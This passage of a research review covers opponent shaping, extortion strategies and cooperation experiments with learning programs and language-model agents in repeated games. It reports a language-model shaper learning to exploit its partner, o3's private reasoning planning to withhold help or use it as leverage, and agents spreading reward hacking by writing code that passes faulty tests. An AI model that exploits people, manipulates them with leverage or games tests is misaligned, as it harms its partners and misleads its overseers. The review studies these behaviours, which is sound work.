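Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, close to permanent defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and most of them learned something like tit-for-tat without being programmed to. When a LOLA learner was paired with a naive one, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than learners in all-naive pairs, but the LOLA learner gained more. Foerster and colleagues described LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner.

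LOLA requires access to its partner's rewards, learning rule, learning rate and current policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the last requirement by having the agent estimate the partner's policy from its moves. In Coins, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA learners picked up were their own colour when they had full access to the partner's parameters. With estimates, the share was about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that a player would get by taking every coin.

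The assumption about the learning rule is also false whenever two LOLA learners meet, since each models the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each learner expects to shape its partner without having to adapt to being shaped. As a result, LOLA learners can move away from outcomes that ought to be stable. COLA tries to make the two learners' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another fix, stable opponent shaping, which blends LOLA with a simpler look-ahead rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

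*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reviews a second family of methods, which began with Model-Free Opponent Shaping in 2022. These methods replace the formula with trial and error on a longer timescale. The shaper plays a series of games against a partner that learns after each one. The shaper updates its own policy only at the end of the series, to maximise its total reward. It can therefore learn how its behaviour affects what the partner learns, without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. The drawback is that the roles are fixed, with the partner learning quickly and the shaper slowly.

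### The arithmetic of extortion

A player who uses extortion makes cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player who remembers only the last round can impose such terms. Most researchers had previously assumed that no simple strategy could do this.

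Take the payoffs most common in this literature: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects on a cooperator. The extortioner wants its gain over mutual defection to be three times its partner's. If s₁ and s₂ are their average scores, this means

s₁ − 1 = 3(s₂ − 1).

In a long game, the extortioner's average rate of cooperation settles down, so the changes in its probability of cooperating from one round to the next must average zero, whatever the partner does. If p is its probability of cooperating in the next round, the change is p − 1 when it has just cooperated and p when it has just defected. The extortioner can choose its four probabilities so that each change is proportional to its own gain in the last round minus three times the partner's. That difference must then also average zero, so the extortioner's average gain is three times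 the partner's.

| Last round | Gains over 1 (extortioner, partner) | Own gain minus 3 × partner's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2, 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1, 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4, −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant of proportionality here is 1/26. Any positive number up to 1/13 would also work, since it keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

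If the partner always cooperates, only the first and third rows of the table occur. Let x be the share of rounds in which both cooperate. Then x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), so x = 7/11. The partner earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91 a round. The extortioner earns 21/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A partner who always defects ends up with 1 a round. Because the two players' gains rise and fall together, a partner who only seeks a higher score will be led to cooperate fully, which gives the extortioner the larger payoff.

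With a factor of 1 instead of 3 and a constant of 1/5, the same recipe gives the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0. These probabilities define tit-for-tat, so it is the member of the family that enforces equal shares.

Extortion also shows the gap in the tests that Lerer and Peysakhovich used, because an extortioner fails only SelfMatch. Its Safety score is zero, since in the long run it loses nothing to a constant defector. Its IncentC score is positive, since its partner earns 0.91 more by always cooperating than by always defecting. It fails SelfMatch because when two extortioners each demand three times the other's gain, both demands can be met only if neither gains anything, so both end up defecting.

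Press and Dyson noted that a partner with a theory of the extortioner's mind can do better. A partner who understands that the extortioner also wants a higher score can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. The game then resembles the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing works only if the extortioner can change its strategy. *Outlearning extortioners* studies this case and finds that unbending partners can lead a learning extortioner to become fair. People sometimes refuse, but *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that they often gave in when the game was long and they knew their opponent was a program.

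### From mutual extortion to cooperation

An agent can extort a learner only by rewarding it for cooperating, so if two agents try to extort each other, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this is why shaping produces cooperation among selfish learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues tested the idea in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), using agents that had no built-in model of their partner's learning.

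The substitute was in-context learning, in which an agent adapts within one interaction, using only that interaction's history, while its network's parameters stay fixed. Such an agent learns quickly during a game and slowly across games, through training that changes its parameters. It can therefore take both roles that earlier methods had to assign to different agents.

The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. Each player therefore earns 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Each agent was a small recurrent network that could see the whole history of the current game. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, without being told which kind of partner it had. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating,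 one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms that use only the agent's own reward: a standard method called advantage actor-critic, and their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement. Predictive Policy Improvement trains a network to predict the course of the game, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifts play towards the actions that do better in simulation. With both algorithms, the learning agents ended up cooperating with one another.

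They then removed one ingredient at a time. Without the fixed strategies, agents trained only against another learner and ended up in mutual defection. The same happened when the fixed strategies stayed but the agent received a description of its partner at the start of each game. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to work out how to respond from the partner's moves, so it never becomes an in-context learner that another agent can shape.

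To show how cooperation arises, Weis and colleagues also reproduced the process in separate stages.

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and settle on the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking advantage of the way it adapted during a game.
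3. They took two agents that had learned extortion in this way and trained them against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and training then reinforced the change.

The third stage is the least secure. It worked for Predictive Policy Improvement, but pairs trained with actor-critic first moved towards cooperation and then, in some runs, fell back into mutual defection. The algorithms also differed in how well they extorted. The actor-critic extortioner earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation. The Predictive Policy Improvement extortioner earned only about 0.9, because its larger share came from a smaller total.

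Weis and colleagues see this as a scalable path to cooperation for large models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. Their ablations support the claim that a varied pool matters. But their networks were tiny, and the game had two labelled moves.

### Language models as shapers and as targets

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping on language-model agents. Two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters, played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each model gave its move as a single token. When trained independently, the two converged on mutual defection and each earned 1 point per round.

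The researchers then made one copy a shaper. It played series of five games, each of 20 rounds. Its partner updated its parameters after every game, while the shaper updated its parameters only at the end of each series. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a running count of how often each outcome had occurred in the series. After training, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its partner earned 0.10.

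This is worse for the partner than extortion. An extortioner's partner always averages at least as much as it would from mutual defection, so giving in makes sense. Here the partner would have earned ten times as much by defecting. During training, the shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply to a level that kept its partner cooperating, held steady, and then slowly reduced its cooperation to almost nothing. By then the partner presumably tried defection too seldom to learn that it would earn it more. Partners that started out less cooperative took longer to exploit, but the result was nearly the same. Giving an ordinary learner a count of outcomes did not turn it into a shaper, so the shaper's longer view over its partner's updates seems to have been essential.

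Shaping did help both players in some other games. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Of the pairs of independent learners, 90 per cent settled on hunting hares. With a shaper, all pairs settled on the stag, and each player's average payoff rose from 1.30 to 3.96. The shaper can achieve this while pursuing only its own payoff, because the outcome that is best for it is also best for its partner.

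In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper produced mutual cooperation only after Garcia Segura and colleagues raised its payoff for that outcome from 3 to 6. They had also tried rewarding it with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this favoured an outcome in which the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. The result of shaping therefore depends on the shaper's aim, and a selfish aim in a social dilemma led to exploitation. The experiments used one small model that could not send messages, and did not test whether a larger model would be harder to shape or better at shaping others.

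### Teaching a selfish learner without seeing its rewards

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) revisits approximate Markov tit-for-tat and removes two of its requirements. The agent does not see its partner's rewards and need not practise the game beforehand.

1. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take.
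2. It learns the value of each pair of actions to itself. To estimate what the pair is worth to its partner, it swaps the roles and asks what it would gain in the partner's place.
3. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own value, and a defecting policy by subtracting it.
4. It switches between the two policies much as approximate Markov tit-for-tat does, but its running total counts what it has itself lost because its partner did not act as a cooperator would.

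The agent can observe its own losses but not the partner's gains, which the approximate Markov tit-for-tat method adds up. The agent also punishes more harshly, because its defecting policy aims to reduce the partner's reward, not just to increase the agent's own.

The test partner was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on its own reward alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Garcia Segura and colleagues used, two such learners earned a combined 2 points a round. When one such learner played with Morri and colleagues' agent, the joint score rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both were learning from scratch. The agent needed the threat of punishment to achieve this. An agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 points a round, while its selfish partner earned 3.7.

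The method did less well in CleanUp-Lite, a game on a small grid where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Picking an apple earns a point, cleaning earns nothing, and either player can zap the other out of action for five rounds. The agent that could punish attempted about five times as many zaps as cooperative agents playing each other. Its partner cleaned more, but the average joint score was 16, against 18 with the agent that only cooperated and 14 for two selfish learners. Punishment may therefore work poorly when the main difficulty is dividing up the work, especially if it stops the partner from working, though the ranges around these averages overlap.

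Swapping roles also assumes that the partner wants roughly what the agent would want in its place. Pairs of these agents cooperated even when their payoffs differed, as long as both ranked the outcomes in the same order. But the agent would misjudge a partner who ranks them differently, such as a driver who needs the last parking space to get to a hospital. The method also covers only two players, because with more it is unclear whom to punish.

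### What follows for people

A person in a short interaction with a deployed agent resembles the frozen agent in the second stage of Weis and colleagues' experiment, because the person adapts during the game but has no influence on the agent's parameters. Extortion turned into cooperation only in the third stage, when both sides kept training against each other. A person who resists extortion by a deployed agent will therefore not get fairer terms from it unless the developers retrain the agent on its games with people.

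The agents trained in the full mixed pool cooperated with other learners and might do the same with a person, but they had to judge each partner by its moves. Weis and colleagues found that, partway through training, the agents began games against one another by trying to extort and became more cooperative only later in the game. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat. Such an agent might therefore cooperate with a person who retaliates, but mistake a person who keeps trusting it for a fixed strategy that it can safely exploit.

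No person took part in the training, so all this is inference. Just adding people, or models of them, might not solve the problem. If they adapt to the agent without shaping it in return, the agent gets more practice at extortion and more reward for it. The partners most likely to help are those who refuse unfair terms for long enough that the agent learns to offer better ones. Designers could instead penalise the agent for unequal shares, as Hughes and colleagues did with their inequality-averse learners, but Weis and colleagues tried neither approach.

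Most of these shapers also depend on a partner that reliably moves towards higher reward, but people care about fairness too, and they bring habits from a lifetime of dealing with one another.

### Q-learners and people in the same game

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares those habits with what a learning program acquires, using Q-learners and people in 12 versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In every version, a lone defector got 50, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The versions differed in the reward R for mutual cooperation, which was 32, 40 or 48, and in the chance δ of another round, which was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95.

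The researchers used settings for the programs that are common in research on pricing algorithms. The programs were pairs of Q-learners that remembered one round and explored less over time. Training stopped once neither learner had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The researchers trained 1,000 pairs for each version of the game and then recorded 1,000 rounds of play from each pair. The human data came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants, who played at most 15 games each.

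People cooperated more than the programs in all 12 versions, and significantly more in eight. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated in about 60 per cent of rounds and the programs in fewer than 1 per cent. The programs cooperated most at δ = 0.9 and R = 48, in 66 per cent of rounds, compared with 89 per cent for people. These results are compatible with the finding of *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners and people cooperate under similar conditions. Both groups generally cooperated more as R and δ rose, but people began to do so in less favourable games.

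The result depends partly on how much the programs explore. With far more exploration, they cooperated slightly more than people when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48. In most of the harder games, the extra exploration left their cooperation as low as before or lowered it further.

The strategies differed as well. Where cooperation was most attractive, with δ at least 0.9 and R at least 40, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of the human strategies. The random strategies in Weis and colleagues' pool are very unlike these. In their game, an agent benefits from cooperating with a partner who reacts only to the agent's last move if doing so raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. If the partner's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are both random, that happens one time in eight.

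The Q-learners mostly relied on two other strategies. The first, win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Kasberger and colleagues had not seen the second described before and named it win-shift, lose-shift. It cooperates only after both players have defected, so two programs using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

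That pattern can arise by accident. While two learners keep defecting, each lowers its estimate of the value of defection until cooperation looks better. If both switch at about the same time, both receive R, and the update reinforces the switch.

Kasberger and colleagues compared pairs of people with pairs of programs, not mixed pairs, but the payoffs show what could happen in a mixed pair. If R is 48, a win-stay, lose-shift program and a person playing tit-for-tat who both start by cooperating will each earn 48 a round until one of them makes a mistake. They then enter a three-round cycle that never includes mutual cooperation, and each averages 29. With a win-shift, lose-shift program, the cycle starts at once. A person playing grim trigger never cooperates again after the first defection. Either program then cooperates every second round and averages 18.5, while the person averages 37.5.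 The programs' way of returning to cooperation after a defection works well between copies of the same program but badly with the way people retaliate.

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) paired people online with learning programs that either imitated human players or maximised profit. People's cooperation depended on the kind of program they faced and on its strategy.

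The Q-learners also learned different strategies when they changed partners during training. In the main experiment, each program kept one partner, whereas the people changed partners after every game. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched programs in groups of ten, as they had done with people, the win-shift, lose-shift strategy disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation fell below 10 per cent except at δ = 0.95 with R at 40 or 48. At δ = 0.9 and R = 40, people who changed partners in the same way cooperated in about 80 per cent of rounds.

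## Simulations of language-model agents meeting unfamiliar partners

The Q-learners' win-shift, lose-shift strategy works well between copies of the same program but would do badly with people who retaliate, and a self-play test would not show this.

### From copies to strangers

An agent that does well with copies of itself may be cooperative, or it may share a habit with them that no other agent has. Cross-play separates these two cases by pairing the agent with others that different people built or trained. It also requires many more pairings, since 16 agents make 16 pairs of copies but 120 mixed pairs. Designers can still tune an agent to partners they know about, so the strictest tests hold some partners back until the designers have finished. DeepMind's Melting Pot benchmark, released in 2021, tested reinforcement-learning agents among unfamiliar partners in this way.

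Language-model agents are easier to test on many games than Q-learners, which have to train on each game separately. A language-model agent can read the rules of a new game and play it immediately.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that applied the Melting Pot approach to language models. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for a simulation in which characters talk and act in plain text. The teams wrote the code around the model, such as its memory and prompts. They all used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so a richer team could not win by using a better one.

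The agents faced five kinds of situation:

- Contestants on a reality show talk, then play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Friends want to meet at a pub but have different favourites, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, all get higher wages, but anyone who keeps working earns that day's pay.
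- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy their own villagers.

The organisers wrote background characters with simple strategies, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. In resident scenarios, copies of the agent being tested made up most of the group, with a few background characters among them, to show whether a cooperative majority could withstand a selfish minority. In visitor scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others did things. Teams practised on public scenarios, but the organisers used held-out scenarios and characters for the final scores. The leading agents also played one another.

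On a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest, the average agent scored 0.426. Only five agents clearly outperformed a simple baseline agent. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the worst agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Both skills matter in a group dilemma. For example, a worker who wants a strike has to persuade others to join and deal with those who keep working, because an agent that only strikes loses its pay.

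The scores probably understate what language models can do. Several teams said their agents did much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests the agents had overfitted to those scenarios. Gemma 2 was also small and sometimes lost track of the task. A larger model would probably be more persuasive, though not necessarily better at enforcing norms.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Whereas the contest kept the rules fixed and looked for better agents, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary models and changed the rules in *CoopEval*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering) and one without.

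The models played four dilemmas in every combination of partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector got 3 points, two cooperators 2 each, two defectors 1 each, and a lone cooperator 0. The public goods game had three players and a multiplier of 1.5. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Naming 4 against a 5 pays 6 points, while matching the 5 pays only 5, and the same reasoning leads both players down to 2.

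The prompts left out the names of the games and told each model to maximise its own points. When the models played a single round with no further rules, the recent ones nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, often cooperated, about half the time in most of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Defection is the right answer under those instructions, so it is more useful to test whether the models cooperate when a change in the rules makes cooperation the right answer. Tewolde and colleagues tried four such changes, which the Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate.

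- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and they see the last three rounds. Defecting against a grim-trigger partner gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, of which there are four on average.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each sees the other's recent record. A player who defects against one partner may find that the next has read about it and defects too. A fuller version of the record also includes the earlier partners' own histories, which can help to distinguish an unprovoked defection from a punishment.
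- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator with a publicly known rule move for them. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If the partner delegates, delegating pays 2 points and defecting pays 1. If the partner defects instead, delegating and defecting both pay 1.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves, provided everyone signs. Suppose a lone defector has to pay the partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then pays 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector pays 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is now better whatever the partner does.

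The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues report average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. These payoffs are not cooperation rates, but they can be converted to cooperation rates in two of the games. Before rescaling, the average payoff in their Prisoner's Dilemma is 1 plus the share of cooperative moves, and in their public goods game it is 1 plus half that share.

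| Rules | Payoff, all four games (0 to 1) | Cooperation, Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 0.07 | 10% | 3% |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 77% | 33% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 41% | 17% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 36% | 10% |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 83% | 47% |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 84% | 88% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation, provided that another round is likely enough in games that repeat. So the large differences in the table come from how the models play. Repetition worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game but poorly in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. In those two harder games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, so they were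 not "nice" in Axelrod's sense. The public goods game is also difficult because retaliating against one defector hurts the third player too.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by about half when partners varied and the models had to rely on reputation instead of repeated play with the same partner. This drop matters most for a mixed population, because an agent in public use will often meet a partner only once. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. More surprisingly, they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

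Models can respond to reputation in a simpler setting. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 62 per cent of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42 per cent with those who had a bad one. The difficulty may lie in reading long, complicated records. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that the cooperation rate of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning switched off, fell from 99 to 25 per cent in one dilemma as it was shown a longer history. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, contributed almost every time in a public goods game, whatever the length of the history.

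Contracts raised the total payoff, but the models did not share it evenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the payoff scale, more than universal cooperation would give it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, although its average varied widely between runs. Contracts and mediators also need someone to enforce them, which traders on a single platform may have but drivers at a junction do not.

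Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users moving to the models that earn more. Without any mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the more cooperative models lost users. It rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, and reached 1.00 with mediation or contracts. These gains are encouraging for a market made up only of machines, but they come from replacing models that play badly, which can't be done with the people in a mixed population.

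### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

An earlier experiment had suggested that it does. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven language-model agents at a time play 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave its target one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The prompt included the rules but did not give the agents a goal.

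Llama-3.3-70B, which has no special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 average in the human experiment on which this one was based. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. The written explanations from o1-mini included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

Contrary to the paper's title, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. The two types of model also differ in other aspects of their training, so the comparison between them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. All the models date from early 2025 or before and are several generations behind current ones.

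Newer tests do not support a general rule that reasoning reduces cooperation. In the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, recent models without reasoning defected as reliably as those with it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) offers the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the social dilemmas and similar games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of this variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. Where a model came in versions with and without reasoning, the two cooperated at similar rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it, and both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time.

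The extremes of Affonso's range are not quite comparable, because GPT-5 Nano and 15 other models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per game and strategy. But cooperation among the 16 that played one another still ranged from 1.5 to 56.8 per cent. Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. A company that upgrades its agent may therefore find that it becomes much more or less cooperative with customers.

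*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It tested models on group tasks in which they lost nothing by helping others, so payoffs could not explain a refusal to help. About 39 per cent of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3 contained explicit plans to withhold help or use it as leverage. Those of Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which can also reason, contained no such plans.

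Reasoning may matter more for when a model stops cooperating. Affonso told the models that each game would last ten rounds, so they could defect in the tenth without retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* found a similar split in the last round with generous partners, when Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated and GPT 5.2 always defected. An average over all rounds hides this difference, and a trusting partner could lose a great deal if the last round has the highest stakes.

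### Training a model to cooperate

If training shapes cooperation this much, developers could train for it directly. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made their models greedy, while rewarding the models for the joint score made them easy to exploit. They therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method of opponent shaping. LOLA, another such method, is impractical for large models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters.

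Reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better things turn out after it than they do on average. Let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the advantages of the agent's action in round t for the agent and for its partner. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [the sum of γ^(t−k) A₁(k) over all earlier rounds k],

where γ discounts for time and β sets the strength of the new term. If the agent has recently done better than usual, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has done worse, the sum is negative, and training favours actions that hurt the partner. For example, suppose an action is worth 3 points to the partner. If the sum is 2, the action gets a bonus of 6βγ. If the sum is −2, it gets a penalty of the same size. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate, although nobody has programmed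 a rule such as tit-for-tat. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero, every run ended in greedy play.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight runs, pairing it with current and earlier versions of itself. The hardest test was the bargaining game with messages. In each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which player values the coins at 10 points each and which at 1. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. The players do best in the long run if they are honest about their hands and the one who values the coins more takes them all.

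| Partner of the trained agent | Agent's points per round | Partner's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

For comparison, two greedy agents earn 27.5 each and two unconditional cooperators earn 49.9 each. The trained agent therefore loses little against a greedy partner, while an unconditional cooperator gets only 17.5 against one. When Piche and colleagues froze the trained agent and trained a new, selfish model against it, the new model learned to cooperate instead of exploiting the agent.

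The agent does less well at not exploiting others. An unconditional cooperator earns 37.1 points with it, nearly 13 fewer than with another cooperator. Part of this loss probably comes from two of the eight runs, in which the agent's behavior became greedy. The same method failed on Olmo 3, a model from another family, whose output became garbled in all three runs. Prompting was no substitute for training, because instructions to reciprocate worked in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the two bargaining games. The partners in the table were unfamiliar only in their training, since they all came from the same Qwen model.

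### Machine partners and the goal in the prompt

Most of these experiments use small groups, so they don't test how habits spread from agent to agent in large groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94 per cent of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. Agents cheated by writing code that passed a faulty test, which the instructions forbade. The task was not a social dilemma, so the result shows that conduct can spread among agents but not that defection does.

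The results may also depend on the goal stated in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, who told it to maximise its own points, but cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in Affonso's repeated games. Either the repetition or the stated goal may explain the difference. Affonso planned to vary the goal but did not do so at scale. Deployed agents get their goals from their owners, and an agent told to get the lowest price today may treat a supplier very differently from one told to keep that supplier for years.

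The same model can behave very differently in different experiments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost everything in the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and, oddly, 22 per cent after its partner had defected. The two experiments used different games, wording and partners, so neither result establishes the model's general level of cooperation.

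The main limitation of these experiments is that nearly every partner was a machine. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared their agents with the people in the original experiment. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed about as much as people did, punished about once for every 17 rewards, and GPT-4o never punished. A model that has only interacted with other models may therefore be unprepared for how people respond when it contributes too little, and may do nothing when a person takes advantage of it.

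## Experiments with people facing programs designed to win or exploit cooperation

Few people will play more than about a hundred rounds of a game, but most learning algorithms need thousands. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, ran eight algorithms against copies of themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma. After 100 rounds, one algorithm, S++, had reached mutual cooperation, two had settled on mutual defection, and five were still playing more or less at random.

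The researchers then tested S++ with people. Fifty-eight participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played four games of 50 to 57 rounds. They played each game with four partners: another person, S++, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm and a program similar to tit-for-tat. Nobody told them which partner they had, and their pay depended on their scores. S++ earned about as much with people as people earned with one another, while the older algorithm earned less.

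That was a low standard, because the people often failed to reach a compromise with each other. Crandall and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that S++ and a person reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. S++ cooperated far more with copies of itself.

### The best player among machines

The tests against other programs had not predicted this. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in all 144 games that arise when two players with two moves each strictly rank the four outcomes. The games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds, and the six measures of performance included the average score over all partners, the worst-case score and success in elimination tournaments. S++ came first, with an average rank of 1.2. Bully, a strategy that holds out for the larger share, came third with 4.8. Ordinary Q-learning averaged 14.4 and generalised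 tit-for-tat 15.3.

S++ also bullies other players when it can. In the game of Chicken, each player can give way or hold firm. Holding firm is best if the other gives way, but if both hold firm, both get the worst outcome. When two copies of S++ played each other, both began by holding firm and switched to a fair arrangement when that failed. S++ learned to give way to Bully, but it held firm against a weaker learner until that learner accepted the worse deal.

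All six measures reward this because they count only what the algorithm earns. A person who gives in easily would be in the weaker learner's position.

### How S# chooses and talks

Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ did poorly with people because it could not talk. People rely on cheap talk to settle on a way of cooperating, so the team built S# by adding messages to S++.

1. From the rules of the game, S# computes a set of possible bargains between the players, some equal and some not.
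2. It builds two expert strategies around each of five bargains. One simply plays its part in the bargain. The other also punishes a partner who departs from it, until the departure has cost the partner more than it gained. S# has a few further experts, including a cautious strategy and a simple learning algorithm.
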